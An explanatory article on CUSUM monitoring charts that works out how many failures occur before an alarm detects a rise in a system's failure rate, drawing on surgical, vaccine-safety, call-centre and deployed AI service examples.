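# Harm accumulated before a monitoring alarm fires

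## What is a monitoring alarm, and why do failures come before it?

A monitoring alarm is a signal that a system in use has begun to fail more often than it used to. Factories use such alarms to track defective parts, and surgical units use them to track deaths after operations. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using them on deployed AI services too, since a model update or a change in the mix of users can alter how a service behaves. Some harm always comes before the alarm, because the evidence for it consists of failures, and until enough of them have happened, a rise in the failure rate looks the same as bad luck. The amount of harm depends on how often the system normally fails, how large the increase is, how heavily people use the system, and how much evidence its operator requires.

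An interaction is one use of the monitored system, such as a query to a chatbot, a trip in a robotaxi, or an operation in a hospital. Traffic is the number of interactions in a given period. A failure is an interaction with the harmful outcome the monitor counts. The baseline rate, p0, is the share of interactions that fail when the system is working normally, and it is rarely zero. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) uses records from a British heart surgery centre where 143 of 2,218 patients died within 30 days of surgery in 1992 and 1993, a baseline rate of about 6.5%. The increase ratio, k, is the failure rate after a change divided by the baseline rate. If deaths at that centre had risen to 13%, k would have been 2.

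Someone has to define a failure before monitoring starts, and definitions differ widely. For the heart surgeons, it was a death within 30 days. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracks the software's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, so a failure is a missed cancer. The arithmetic below assumes that the monitor records every failure correctly and immediately.

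### Why the alarm cannot fire at the first cluster

Failures that occur independently are unevenly spaced in time. Suppose a service has a baseline failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and handles 10,000 interactions a day, and each day's record is divided into ten blocks of 1,000. A block contains one failure on average, but about one block in twelve contains three or more by chance. If three or more failures in a block triggered an alarm, the operator would get at least one alarm on more than half of the days when the failure rate had not changed. If the rate then doubled, about one block in three would contain three or more failures. Such a block is only about four times as common after the doubling as before it, so it is weak evidence of a change.

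Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in 1931 to separate the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation with a cause that someone could find and remove (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*). Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett's *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective* treats several defective items in quick succession as a sign that quality has fallen. The mathematical problem behind such a rule is to work out how often random points on an infinite line cluster by chance.

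False alarms take time to check, and they also lead people to stop responding. This is best documented in hospital wards. KFF Health News' *Sounding An Alarm On Alarms* reported an estimate by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals need no clinical intervention. Staff turn such alarms down or off. The commission's database held reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a similar case at sea, in which the crew of a trawler off Scotland switched off a flood alarm that kept waking them for nothing, and three of them drowned when the vessel flooded in April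 2016.

These alarms each concern a single patient or boat, and the nurses' figure is self-reported, so none of this evidence measures how quickly the operator of an AI service would lose patience with false alarms. Results from experiments with drivers are also less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which frequent false alarms lowered compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed, and its own participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. The size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an alarm that is usually false is a poor reason to suspend a service, so an operator who expects to act on alarms has to keep false ones rare.

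The false-alarm interval is the average wait between alarms when the failure rate has not changed. Statisticians call it the in-control average run length. It has no standard value like the 5% level in ordinary significance tests. Much of the research literature uses 200 or 370 observations out of habit, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing the interval by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed one, and they mention a study of dengue-carrying mosquitoes that set it at ten years. The chart that Steiner and colleagues designed for the heart surgery centre would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once in nine years. The operator lengthens the interval by requiring more failures as evidence before the alarm fires.

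### The CUSUM chart, step by step

A monitor needs a rule for adding up evidence as it comes in. The first such rule came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) tells the story from the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who directed a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia University. Tests of new ordnance took thousands of rounds, and an officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could often tell much sooner whether the new type was far better or far worse than hoped. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who within days found tests that could stop early and were more powerful than the existing ones. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) defines a procedure with three possible decisions after every observation: accept the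 hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation.

In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge adapted the idea behind Wald's test, which ends once it reaches a verdict, to the continuous inspection of a production line. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for an increase, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. It has no stopping rule for when quality is good. Page also gave the average run length its second meaning. When quality has deteriorated, it measures the delay, and therefore the amount of scrap produced, before anyone corrects the fault.

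The scores that enter the total come from a comparison of two hypotheses: that the failure rate is still p0, and that it has risen to k times p0. A failure is k times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. Evidence of this kind multiplies, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each failure adds ln k to the total. An interaction without a failure is slightly less probable if the rate has risen, and the logarithm of that ratio is very nearly −(k − 1)p0 when failures are rare. The whole chart is then one line of arithmetic, repeated at every interaction:

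new total = max(0, old total + ln k if the interaction failed − (k − 1)p0)

Steiner and colleagues use the exact scores, which matter when failures are common. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death among their lowest-risk patients (2.5% risk) adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. When failures are as rare as 1 in 1,000, the approximate deduction is off by less than 0.2%. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) covers the continuous-time version, where failures arrive at some rate per hour and the rate jumps.

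The operator chooses the k in the formula before any change has happened. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines the raised rate as the smallest failure probability that the hospital would find unacceptable. The actual increase may be larger or smaller.

Take a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000, a chart designed for a doubling (k = 2), and a threshold of 4. Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.69. Each interaction subtracts 0.001, so a thousand of them subtract 1. An uneventful stretch of the record might run like this:

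| Event | Change | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 400 interactions without a failure | none, as the total is already zero | 0 |
| a failure | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 300 interactions without a failure | −0.30 | 0.39 |
| a failure | +0.69 | 1.09 |
| 900 interactions without a failure | −0.90 | 0.19 |
| a failure | +0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 interactions without a failure | −0.88, stopping at zero | 0 |

At the baseline rate, a failure comes on average once in a thousand interactions, so the total loses 1 for every 0.69 it gains and keeps falling back to zero. After the rate doubles, a failure comes on average every 500 interactions. Each failure adds 0.69 and the interactions between failures subtract 0.50, so the total rises by about 0.19 per failure. If failures came at even intervals, starting from a total of zero, the nineteenth would set off the alarm. Real failures come irregularly, so the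 number needed to set it off varies, but its average follows from the same quantities.

The total rises only when something fails, so the alarm can fire only at a failure. Even if failures came back to back, five would bring the total to only 3.46, and the sixth would carry it past the threshold of 4. An operator could lower the threshold to 0.6 to get an alarm at the first failure, but the alarm would then also fire at every failure during normal service, which happens once in a thousand interactions on average.

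The floor at zero keeps past good results from offsetting later failures. Without it, a system that had run well for a year would have a total far below zero, and after a sudden deterioration the total would first have to climb back to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, say the rule is used in surgery so that the chart picks up a decline quickly, even right after a series of good results.

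### What the threshold buys

With a threshold of 4, the alarm fires when the record since the total was last zero is about 55 times as probable under a doubled failure rate as under the baseline (e⁴ ≈ 54.6). Chance alone can still trigger the alarm, because the chart runs indefinitely. In the example, the false-alarm interval is about 207,000 interactions.

How long that is depends on traffic. At 10,000 interactions a day, it is three weeks. At a million a day, the same chart would give nearly five false alarms every day, and people would soon ignore them. To cut that to one false alarm a year, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 11.4. It would then take at least seventeen failures to set off the alarm, even if they came back to back. Failures arrive faster in heavy traffic, so the alarm may still fire sooner, but more failures will have happened by then.

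An operator can make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in detection delay. As *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) sets out, the average delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the interval between false alarms once that interval is long. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to the threshold, whatever its previous level. In the example, the alarm then needs three or four more failures to fire if they come in immediate succession, or about twelve more if they come at the doubled rate.

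Even a better chart would take time to signal. No rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM, provided that the rates before and after the change are the ones in its formula. Other ways of scoring can be much slower. Steiner and colleagues compared their CUSUM with a chart that adds up actual deaths minus predicted deaths, setting both to one false alarm in 9,600 patients. After the odds of death doubled, the CUSUM took 215 patients on average to signal and the simpler chart took 485.

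### Total failures and excess failures

N is the expected number of failures from the moment the failure rate rises until the alarm fires. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, though usually nobody can tell which. If the rate rises to k times the baseline, the baseline rate would have produced N/k failures over the same interactions, so the excess due to the change is N(1 − 1/k). In the example, nine or ten of the nineteen evenly spaced failures are excess. The excess is nine in ten failures if the rate rises tenfold, but only one in six if it rises by a fifth.

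The total number of failures is both the evidence the alarm needs and the number of people harmed while that evidence comes in. The excess over the baseline is the harm caused by discovering the change late, since an operator who had noticed and reversed it at once would have prevented only those failures. The baseline failures are no less harmful to the people who suffer them, but they result from the decision to run the system at all. Hospitals can track the excess directly with the chart in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which plots the running difference between observed and expected outcomes. This plot is easier to read as a tally of harm than a sum of log-likelihood scores, although the log-likelihood sum raises an alarm sooner.

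### Alarms about a rate and checks on a single output

An alarm of this kind tracks the system's failure rate and does not predict whether the next interaction will go wrong. Xie distinguishes two questions, "Is this answer good?" and "Has the system's behavior changed?" A filter that reads a chatbot's reply before the user sees it addresses the first. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests monitors of that type, which follow one conversation or one chain of reasoning and can raise an alarm partway through. In that paper, the delay is the fraction of the conversation's steps that the model completes before the alarm, and a false alarm is a safe conversation that the monitor flags. A check on a single output can stop a failure it recognizes the first time it occurs, while a rate alarm relies on counting failures that have already got through.

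The two can work on the same system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers AI "judges" that assess the output of clinical software, such as an automated scribe's notes, and in some uses block unsafe outputs. It proposes that clinicians audit a random sample of cases and that a CUSUM track how often they disagree with the judge. If the scribe began to leave out follow-up instructions and the judge kept scoring its notes as before, no check on a single note would reveal the problem, but the clinicians' disagreements would reveal it once enough had accumulated.

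## How many failures occur before the alarm fires?

After the failure rate rises, the CUSUM's total increases on average with each interaction, and the alarm fires when the total reaches the threshold h. The number of failures before the alarm depends on how much evidence each failure provides. The calculation below assumes that failures are rare and independent, that the rate jumps in one step from p0 to k times p0, and that the operator has tuned the CUSUM to exactly that k.

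### The evidence in each failure

After the increase, a share kp0 of interactions fail. Each failure adds ln k to the total, and each interaction subtracts (k − 1)p0. The average change per interaction is therefore

kp0 ln k − (k − 1)p0 = p0(k ln k − k + 1)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler information. It is the average evidence that one observation supplies for the new rate over the old one. To climb from zero to h, the total needs about h divided by this amount in interactions. Multiplying by kp0 turns interactions into failures:

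N ≈ h / (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

The denominator is the average evidence per failure, after the deductions for the interactions since the last one. When the failure rate doubles, it is 0.193, the average rise per failure in the earlier example, so each failure makes the record about 21% more favourable to a doubled rate on average. When the rate rises tenfold, each failure makes the record about four times as favourable to a tenfold rate on average.

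The same chart can be updated at each failure. The update adds ln k to the score and subtracts (k − 1) times the wait since the previous failure, measured in units of the average wait at the baseline rate. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses a score of this kind.

The baseline rate cancels out of the formula for N because when failures are rarer, each uneventful interaction subtracts proportionally less. With a threshold of 4, detecting a doubling takes about 21 failures, whether the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. The system with the lower rates needs a thousand times as many interactions to produce those failures, so at equal traffic the same harm accumulates a thousand times more slowly.

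The formula is an approximation based on Wald's equation, in which the average step multiplied by the average number of steps equals the average height at which the total stops. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, sets out this equation. The total usually stops a little above the threshold, because the last failure carries it past. For a doubling, the overshoot is at most 0.69, which could add as many as 3.6 failures. The floor at zero reduces the number of failures before the alarm, because it stops deductions from taking the total below zero.

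El Karoui, Loisel and colleagues (2013) derive explicit formulas for the chart's performance from ruin theory, the mathematics of an insurer running out of capital. For a doubling and a threshold of 4, with the total starting from zero, an exact calculation of this type gives an average of about 17 failures before the alarm, about four fewer than the simple formula gives.

### How the size of the increase matters

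The table applies the formula with a threshold of 4. The last column gives the false-alarm interval for a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Increase ratio (k) | Evidence per failure | Failures before the alarm (N) | Excess failures | Interactions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0044 | about 900 | 83 | 11 million |
| 1.5 | 0.072 | 55 | 18 | 610,000 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 21 | 10 | 207,000 |
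| 3 | 0.43 | 9 | 6 | 81,000 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6 | 5 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 3 | 3 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Total failures range from 1 to about 900, while excess failures range from 1 to 83. A 10% rise takes a long time to detect, but ten of every eleven failures in that time would have happened anyway. For small increases, the exact averages are lower than the formula gives, at about 690 failures for a 10% rise and 44 for a 50% rise. For large increases, the two hardly differ.

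The last column shows that a threshold of 4 gives different false-alarm intervals on different charts. On a chart tuned to a hundredfold increase, a single failure adds 4.6, so every failure sets off the alarm, even when the failure rate has not risen. To get a longer false-alarm interval, the operator has to wait for at least two failures. A chart tuned to a tenfold increase needs a threshold of about 6.5 to match the doubling chart's interval of 207,000 interactions, which raises its N from three to between four and five.

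The chart therefore detects large increases in the failure rate after few failures, even with a strict limit on false alarms. Increases of 50% or less take many more failures to detect, and the operator may also have tuned the chart to the wrong ratio for them.

### Comparison with exact calculations

Vaccine safety monitoring offers an independent check on these figures. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva (2017) calculated exact detection times for a type of test that compares c, the number of adverse events so far, with μ, the number expected at the baseline rate. The test raises a signal when c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) reaches a critical value. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, runs that type of test on weekly feeds of health records.

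The test estimates the size of the increase from the data, so nobody has to choose k in advance. If events come evenly at double the baseline rate, c is twice μ and the expression becomes c(ln 2 − ½), or 0.193 per event. This is the same evidence per failure as on a CUSUM tuned to a doubling.

The longest surveillance for which Kulldorff and Silva tabulate detection times continues until the baseline rate would have produced 200 events, and its critical value is 4.07. They measure the time to a signal in events expected at the baseline rate, so multiplying it by the factor by which the rate has increased gives the actual number of events.

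| Increase ratio | Average time to signal, in expected baseline events | Actual events by then | Events by the formula, h = 4.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33.00 | 50 | 56 |
| 2 | 9.62 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 6 | 6 |

The formula's result is about an eighth too high for the smallest increase and nearly exact for the largest. These figures cover only events in the monitored population. Kulldorff and Silva point out that most people who receive a vaccine are outside the surveillance system, so the harm nationwide is greater.

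Kulldorff and Silva also tested a rule that forbids a signal before a minimum number of events. The rule removes the earliest false alarms, so the critical value can be lower for the same overall risk of a false alarm. Requiring three events reduces the average number of events before a signal from 19.2 to 18.5 for a doubling. Requiring six makes the test slower for a fourfold increase, at 7.1 events instead of 6.3. They recommend a minimum of four, but this saves less than one event in these cases.

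Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, compared several charts that hospitals use. A Shewhart chart plots the share of bad outcomes in successive groups of patients. Another chart plots a moving average that gives recent patients more weight. The third, a CUSUM, was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a bad outcome and had a limit of about 3.5. The researchers set all three to roughly the same false-alarm interval and reported how many patients each needed to raise an alarm.

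When the rate of bad outcomes doubled from a baseline of 1% to 2%, the CUSUM signalled after an average of 750 patients, or 15 bad outcomes. The moving average took 990 patients and the Shewhart chart 1,000, or about 20 bad outcomes each. After a rise to 3%, the CUSUM signalled after about 10 bad outcomes, the moving average after 10 or 11, and the Shewhart chart after 18. With a threshold of 3.5, the formula gives 18 bad outcomes for the doubling, and the exact calculation for rare failures gives 14, close to the 15 that Neuburger and colleagues found.

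The choice of chart changes the harm by a third for a doubling and by nearly half for a tripling, but even with the best chart, ten or more failures occur before the alarm fires. The heart surgery figures from the earlier comparison by Steiner and colleagues are of similar magnitude. Doubling the odds of death at that centre would have raised mortality to about 12%, so about 26 of the 215 patients treated before the CUSUM signalled would have died.

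The vaccine test and the hospital charts limit false alarms differently. Kulldorff and Silva's vaccine test has a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole of a finite surveillance period. Neuburger and colleagues' hospital charts run indefinitely, with an average of about 14,400 patients between false alarms, or 144 bad outcomes at the baseline rate.

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that waits between false alarms approximately follow an exponential distribution when they are long. We can therefore compare the hospital CUSUM and the vaccine test by their chance of a false alarm. Over a period with 200 expected bad outcomes, the hospital CUSUM has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 5% for the vaccine test.

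The vaccine test needs only four more failures to detect a doubling, despite raising far fewer false alarms, because it tests for an increase that began on the first day. This suits a new vaccine, whose side effects are present from the start, but it makes the test slow to detect deterioration in a service that has run normally for months. Suppose that 100 events have occurred where 100 were expected, and the rate then doubles. If events arrive evenly, the vaccine test needs about 70 more to reach 4.07, because the good record at the start dilutes the bad one. A CUSUM avoids this dilution because its statistic cannot fall below a floor, so the good record does not build up.

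### What traffic and the false-alarm limit change

Traffic determines how quickly the failures arrive, but it does not appear in the formula for N. For example, if a baseline failure rate of 1 in a million doubles and the chart's threshold is 4, the 21 failures take about ten million interactions. That is about ten days at a million interactions a day, or 15 minutes at a billion a day.

The same chart gives a false alarm once in 207 million interactions. That is one about every seven months at a million interactions a day, and nearly five every day at a billion. To keep the seven-month interval after a thousandfold rise in traffic, the operator has to make false alarms a thousand times rarer per interaction. This adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the threshold, so about 36 more failures occur before the alarm fires.

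| Interactions a day | Threshold | Failures before the alarm | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.0 | 21 | 10 days |
| 10 million | 6.3 | 33 | 39 hours |
| 100 million | 8.6 | 45 | 5 hours |
| 1 billion | 10.9 | 57 | 41 minutes |

The busiest service (last row) detects the doubling about 370 times sooner than the quietest (first row), but its users suffer nearly three times as many failures before the alarm fires. Ranking these two services by detection speed therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by harm to users.

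The threshold depends on the number of ordinary failures per day, which is the daily traffic multiplied by the baseline failure rate. A lower baseline rate therefore offsets heavier traffic. A service with a billion interactions a day and a baseline rate of 1 in a billion can use the same threshold as one with a million interactions a day and a baseline rate of 1 in a million, and both have the same N. Making a system safer at constant traffic reduces the harm before the alarm only if the operator uses the drop in ordinary failures to lower the threshold.

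Making false alarms rarer lets more failures occur before the alarm fires, and how many more depends heavily on how much the failure rate has increased. Once the interval between false alarms is long, doubling it adds ln 2 to the threshold. This allows 3.6 more failures if the failure rate has doubled, half a failure more if it has risen tenfold, and nearly 160 more if it has risen by 10%. An operator who worries mainly about large increases can therefore make false alarms very rare with few additional failures.

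These figures assume that the operator knows how many interactions occur. If a service logs every interaction, busy and quiet hours make no difference, because the chart subtracts evidence for each interaction, not each hour. Some monitors record only the events, not the total number of interactions.

Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, applied a CUSUM to incoming calls at a French insurer's call centre, with the aim of bringing in extra staff in time. Most weekdays brought 1,000 to 1,500 calls, and Saturdays far fewer. This difference accounted for nearly 97% of the variation in daily calls, so they made the CUSUM's deduction proportional to the number of calls expected in each half-hour. A seasonal peak that the forecast misses can look like a real increase on such a chart, and an unexpected lull can hide a real increase.

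The call centre needed an alarm within minutes or hours. In earlier applications of the same method to insurance claims and deaths, the alarm could take weeks or months. Laub and colleagues note that the two problems may still be comparable, depending on how many events occur per unit of time.

### Why no cleverer rule avoids the delay

In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) considered whether any alarm rule could need far fewer failures. He included only rules whose average time between false alarms is at least some chosen length, and scored each by its average delay in the worst case, when the timing of the change and the record before it are least favourable.

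As *Beyond boundaries* explains, Lorden proved that when the required interval is long, no rule can have a delay shorter than about ln(interval) divided by the evidence per observation. The CUSUM achieves that limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for an interval of any length.

The limit exists because chance alone can produce records that look like a change. A record with evidence x for the raised rate is eˣ times as probable after the change as before it, so it still sometimes occurs by chance at the baseline rate. If a rule usually fired after a change on much less evidence than ln(interval), the same records would occur by chance often enough to break the limit on false alarms. The rule therefore has to wait for more evidence, and no algorithm can make the system generate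 evidence faster than p0(k ln k − k + 1) per interaction.

Lorden and Moustakides measured delay in observations, but the harm consists of failures. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time*, measured delay in events, which arrive at random at a rate that may vary over time. Their measure of delay is N. They proved that the CUSUM minimises the worst-case average number of events between the change and the alarm, when the limit on false alarms is also a number of events. This had not been proved for rising rates, because the functions that describe the CUSUM's performance jump in that case, although specialists had believed that a proof already existed.

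A rule that is optimal in the worst case is not necessarily optimal for a change that comes long after monitoring began. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, compared the CUSUM, which uses only the possible starting point of the change with the strongest evidence, with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which sums the evidence over all possible starting points. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is the best rule for late changes that follow many false alarms.

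The comparison used normally distributed measurements instead of failures. For a shift of half a standard deviation and a false alarm every 1,000 observations, the rival rule took 27.4 observations to detect a late change and the CUSUM took 28.0. The gap was wide only for very small changes. For a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation and a false alarm every 10,000 observations, the rival rule needed about 4,000 observations, roughly 15% fewer than the CUSUM's 4,700.

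*Change-point detection for Lévy processes* warns that the CUSUM's optimality also depends on each further unit of delay adding the same harm, and that the CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule if harm grows too fast compared with the evidence. A modified CUSUM is optimal when harm grows exponentially with delay. The original assumption fits separate failures with separate victims well, but not a fault that spreads from one machine to the next. An operator facing a spreading fault should accept more false alarms to stop it sooner.

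The results also apply only to rules that use the same record of failures and are given both failure rates. A monitor with other information, such as a measurement that shifts before anything fails, could fire earlier without contradicting these results.

### Spread around the average and the timing of the change

With a threshold of 4, the exact average for a doubling is 17 failures, but the standard deviation is about 8. Roughly four times in five, the alarm fires between the 9th and the 26th failure. About one time in twenty, it fires after the 31st. An operator who wants a harm budget that will usually hold should plan for about 30 failures rather than 17.

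A higher threshold raises the average number of failures before the alarm fires, but it also makes that number more predictable relative to the average, because chance clusters of failures matter less when the total has further to climb. With the threshold of 10.9 that suits a billion interactions a day, the exact average is about 53 failures and the standard deviation is about 17.

The average of 17 failures assumes that the total is at zero when the rate rises. This is the worst case for a CUSUM, and it gives the same average delay as a change on the first day of monitoring. After a long period of normal operation, the total is often above zero because of recent ordinary failures. In the example it averages about 0.8, which reduces the average number of failures from 17 to about 15. The earlier failures belong to the baseline, so they do not count towards N.

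Moustakides and colleagues found a similar reduction for normally distributed measurements. With a shift of half a standard deviation and a false alarm every 1,000 observations, the CUSUM's delay was 30.6 observations for a change at the start and 28.0 for one long after the start. Knoth argues in *Some Stylized Facts of the Conditional Expected Delay (CED)* that this makes the usual average delay from a fresh start a poor measure of detection. He recommends calculating the average delay separately for each possible moment of the change, given no earlier false alarm.

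## What if the increase is small, gradual or of unknown size?

The calculations so far assume that the failure rate jumps straight to k times the baseline and that the operator has tuned the chart to that k. Real changes are often smaller than the operator expected, or build up over months. In these cases, the number of failures before the alarm depends heavily on how the operator set up the chart.

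### Small increases

Write a small increase as k = 1 + ε, so that ε is 0.1 for a 10% rise. The evidence per failure, ln k − 1 + 1/k, is then close to ε²/2, which gives

N ≈ 2h/ε²

Halving the increase in the failure rate roughly quadruples the number of failures before the alarm and doubles the number of excess failures. The excess is about εN, or 2h/ε, where ε is the fractional increase, N is the number of failures before the alarm and h is the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 4, a 10% rise takes 900 failures to detect, of which 83 are excess. A 5% rise takes 3,400, with 163 excess, and a 1% rise takes 81,000, with 800 excess.

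The square arises because chance variation grows with the square root of the expected number of failures. If 100 failures are normally expected, the count varies by about 10 either way, and a 10% rise also adds 10. If 10,000 are normally expected, chance moves the count by about 100, while the rise adds 1,000. The increase stands out only when the expected number of failures is several times 1/ε².

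An operator who fixes the false-alarm interval instead of the threshold does slightly better, because a chart for a smaller increase gives fewer false alarms at the same threshold. For a service with a million interactions a day, a baseline of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of one false alarm a year, halving the increase from 10% to 5% raises N from about 1,500 to 4,400, a factor of three. The factor is smaller for larger increases. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) gives 21.0 failures for a doubling and 42.9 for a 50% rise, with a false alarm about every 1,000 failures.

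### A chart tuned to the wrong increase

Suppose that the operator tunes the chart to a ratio r, but the failure rate actually rises to k times the baseline. Each failure adds ln r, and the interactions between failures subtract (r − 1)/k on average. The total climbs only if

k > (r − 1)/ln r

The cut-off is 1.44 for a chart tuned to a doubling and 3.9 for one tuned to a tenfold increase. If the actual increase is below the cut-off, the total keeps falling back to zero, and only a chance cluster of failures can set off the alarm.

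The table shows the average number of failures in the same service before the alarm, with every chart limited to one false alarm a year.

| Actual increase ratio | Chart tuned to that ratio | Chart tuned to 2 | Chart tuned to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,500 | 38,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.2 | 500 | 5,500 | 94,000 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 195 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 27 | 31 | 140 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

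Stricter limits on false alarms also add many more failures before detection when the increase is below the cut-off. If the operator makes false alarms ten times rarer, a chart tuned to a 20% rise needs about 150 more failures to detect one. A chart tuned to a doubling needs about 18,000 failures to detect the same rise, up from 5,500, and each further tightening multiplies that number again. The harm has no upper limit, because a chart that almost never gives a false alarm will also almost never detect such an increase.

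Tuning a chart to an increase that is too small adds fewer failures before the alarm than tuning it to one that is too large. After a tenfold increase, a chart tuned to a doubling needs 20 failures to raise an alarm, compared with 10 for a chart tuned to a tenfold increase. After a doubling, the tenfold chart needs 2,100 failures and the doubling chart needs 55. An operator should therefore tune the chart to the smallest increase that would justify action.

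Bourke's calculations suggest going slightly lower still. The standard setting is optimal only for the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the rate rises. To detect a 50% rise with a false alarm every 100 failures, the best setting he found is the one tuned for a rise of about 24%. Compared with the standard setting, it reduces the average number of failures before the alarm by 2.4% if the rise is 50%, and by almost 7% if the rise is only 25%. The standard setting detects rises above about 63% faster.

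### Covering a range of increases

A monitor can also estimate the ratio from the data, as Kulldorff and Silva's vaccine test does. If the change may come at any time, the monitor has to search every possible starting point and ratio for the combination with the most evidence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the memory and computing time this takes grow with the length of the record. Searching only a recent window keeps both bounded, but the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change. For a small increase, the window has to hold several times 1/ε² failures, or early failures will drop out before enough evidence has accumulated.

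The search also makes chance clusters look more significant, because it picks the ratio that fits them best in hindsight. The operator has to raise the threshold to compensate, and the right amount can be difficult to work out.

The operator can avoid this difficulty by running several charts tuned to different ratios and averaging their likelihood ratios. Each chart's total is a logarithm, so the operator converts it to a likelihood ratio first, then raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. With seven charts, the average is at least a seventh of the largest value, so the combined monitor fires no later than the best of the seven would if its threshold were raised by ln 7, or about 1.9.

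Shin and colleagues prove a false-alarm guarantee for such averages. They use a running score called an e-detector. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever the operator stops is at most the expected number of observations so far. If the alarm fires when the score reaches 1,000, the expected score at a false alarm is at least 1,000, so the average wait for one must be at least 1,000 observations. The guarantee covers averages because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The maximum over ratios generally isn't an e-detector.

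In the example service, a year of normal operation brings 365,000 failures. If the monitor treats the wait before each failure as one observation, setting the alarm at a score of 365,000 guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms. On the logarithmic scale this threshold is 12.8, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary doubling chart, so when the failure rate doubles, the guarantee itself adds about seven failures before the alarm.

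Averaging several charts tuned to different increases is slower than using one with the right tuning, but it avoids the very long delays of one with the wrong tuning. With seven charts tuned to increases by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the average would detect a doubling after a mean of at most 72 failures, compared with 55 for a correctly tuned chart. It would detect a 20% rise after a mean of at most 880, compared with 500 for a correctly tuned chart and 5,500 for the chart tuned to a doubling.

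If the actual ratio falls between two of the seven, slightly more failures occur before the alarm. Shin and colleagues give a bound that covers every ratio in a known range. For ratios from 1.1 to 10 in this example, it adds about 5.6 to the threshold, which means about 29 more failures before the alarm if the rate doubles. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of charts needed depends on the threshold and on how far the changed distributions are from the normal ones. If the operator cannot name a smallest increase, the monitor can add charts for ever smaller ones as the record lengthens, and the number of extra failures before the alarm grows very slowly.

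Singh's *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that an averaging monitor whose alarm permanently withdraws approval limits cumulative excess failures to roughly the square root of the number of interactions. With a monitor tuned to one ratio, these failures can grow in direct proportion to the number of interactions.

### Gradual increases and moving baselines

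A slow drift begins as a very small increase, so the first weeks supply almost no evidence. Suppose that the excess grows steadily, with ε = st, where t is time measured in ordinary failures and s is the pace of the drift. The evidence accumulated by time t is about s²t³/6, and it reaches the threshold when

t ≈ (6h/s²)^(1/3)

If the failure rate rises steadily by s failures per day each day, the excess failures after t days are st²/2. A drift that is eight times slower takes four times as long to detect and causes twice as many excess failures before the alarm. For example, suppose a service normally has 1,000 failures a day, and the rate rises by 1% of that baseline each day. With a threshold of 8, an ideal chart would fire after about eight days and 300 excess failures. If the rate rose by 1% of the baseline every eight days instead, the chart would fire after about a month and 600 excess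 failures.

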